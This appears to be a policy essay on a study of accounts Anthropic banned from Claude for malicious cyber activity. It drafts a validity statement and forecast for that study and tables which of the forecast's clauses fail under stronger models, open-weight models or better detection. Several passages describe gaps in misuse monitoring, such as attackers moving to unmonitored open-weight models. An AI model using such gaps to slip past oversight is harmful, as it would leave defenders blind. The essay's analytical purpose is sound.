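Guru and colleagues give many of the facts needed for a validity statement about their study of accounts banned from Claude, including the dates, the selection rule and the scoring method. They also offer the study as a guide to how people are likely to misuse "increasingly capable models in the near future", but don't say how much more capable or how near. If the bans were spread evenly over the year, the average ban was about nine months old when the study came out on 3 June 2026. At METR's pace, the time horizon grows 5.7-fold in nine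 months.

Here is what a full statement might have looked like on that day:

| Element | Statement |
|---|---|
| Models and dates | Claude models available to the public between March 2025 and March 2026, in the chat app, Claude Code and the API. Mythos Preview is not covered. |
| Actors and harms | People whom Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity and whose methods it could describe in detail. The scores rate risk, not losses. Fraud and biological misuse are not covered. |
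| What monitoring could detect | Activity on Claude that classifiers or investigators noticed. Work done with other models, and most of what happened after a conversation, was out of sight. The share of attackers detected is unknown. |
| Safeguards assumed | Those on Claude during that year. |
| Probability | There is an 80% chance that 50–80% of comparable accounts banned from June to November 2026 will score as medium risk or higher. |
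| Confidence | Low. The data come from one company and two half-years, and better detection may explain part of the change between them. |
| Void if | Anthropic releases a clearly stronger model to the public, an open-weight model matches those covered, or detection, selection or scoring changes. Expires on 30 November 2026. |

The probability is an illustrative judgement based on two projections. The share of riskier accounts would be 56% if it stayed at its level in the second half of the year, and 76% if the odds rose again by the same factor as between the two halves. The range runs from somewhat below 56% to somewhat above 76%.

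Confidence can also differ between parts of the same study. Confidence is high that 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude to move between machines, because anyone with access to the data could recount them. It is low for the forecast, and even lower for any claim about attackers Anthropic never saw.

### Which clauses fail first

The description of the 832 accounts will not become outdated, because it is about the past. Later events could invalidate parts of the forecast, and which parts would depend on the event.

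| | Stronger Claude model | Comparable open-weight model | Better detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and dates | Fails | Holds for Claude only | Holds |
| Actors and harms | May fail, if new people can attack | May fail, if some attackers leave | May fail, if new kinds of attacker are caught |
| What monitoring could detect | Needs new tests | Covers less of all misuse | Fails |
| Safeguards assumed | Need new tests | Attackers can avoid them | May hold |
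| Probability | Fails | May hold for Claude, fails for misuse in general | Fails |

Introducing a stronger model weakens the statement more than any other change. Nobody has yet observed how people misuse that model, and someone has to test the old safeguards on it to find out whether they still work.

Open-weight models are a more confusing case, because Anthropic's forecast could still come true after attackers switch to them. Suppose 1,000 attackers use Claude and 300 move to an open-weight model on their own computers. The remaining 700 might have the same mix of risk scores as before, so Anthropic's figures would look steady or even better while the 300 worked unobserved and without safeguards. The clause about open-weight models would probably have failed within months. If these models stayed four to seven months behind, as in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, they would have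 caught up with the best closed models of March 2026 between July and October.

The clause on detection no longer held by the time the study came out, because Anthropic had already retuned its classifiers. To test its forecast after improving its classifiers, a company has to keep running the old ones on a sample of traffic.

### Do long caveats make an assessment useless?

A page of conditions may not help an official who has to decide something today. Many reports end with a list of limitations that never changes and that nobody acts on, and a company could use such a list to excuse any wrong forecast.

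The remedy is to attach an action to each limit and leave out the limits that have none. For the 832 accounts, four would be enough:

| If this happens | Then do this |
|---|---|
| A stronger Claude model is ready for release | Test it and its safeguards on simulated attacks first, and stop quoting the old forecast |
| An open-weight model catches up | Assume attackers have this help without safeguards, and put more effort into fixing software and investigating break-ins |
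| Detection changes | Run old and new detectors on the same traffic for a month and publish both results |
| The expiry date arrives | Renew the forecast or withdraw it |

A forecast that turns out wrong then still counts as wrong, unless one of these events happened first. ODNI also tells analysts to put a clear main message at the top, to avoid boilerplate, and not to dodge hard judgements for fear of being wrong. The official could read just these two sentences: "More than half of the attackers we ban this autumn will probably be medium risk or worse. Don't use this figure for models released after March." The rest can go on the next page for the people who have to watch for those events.

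A company can set too many triggers for reassessment. With ten triggers that each have a 10% chance of firing in a given month, at least one will fire in about 65% of months. A company that repeated its whole assessment every time would never finish, and its staff would soon ignore the triggers. Signatories of the EU code can run quick automated tests at set points and save the full assessment for releases and material changes. That seems a sensible compromise, as long as the quick tests can detect the change that matters.

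A good statement would also help the hospital's head of security. If she read in December that the forecast had expired in November and that open-weight models had probably caught up, she would know not to rely on its estimate of "low" risk, though she still wouldn't know how high the risk was. She would also know to install security fixes faster and not to count on AI companies to stop her attackers.
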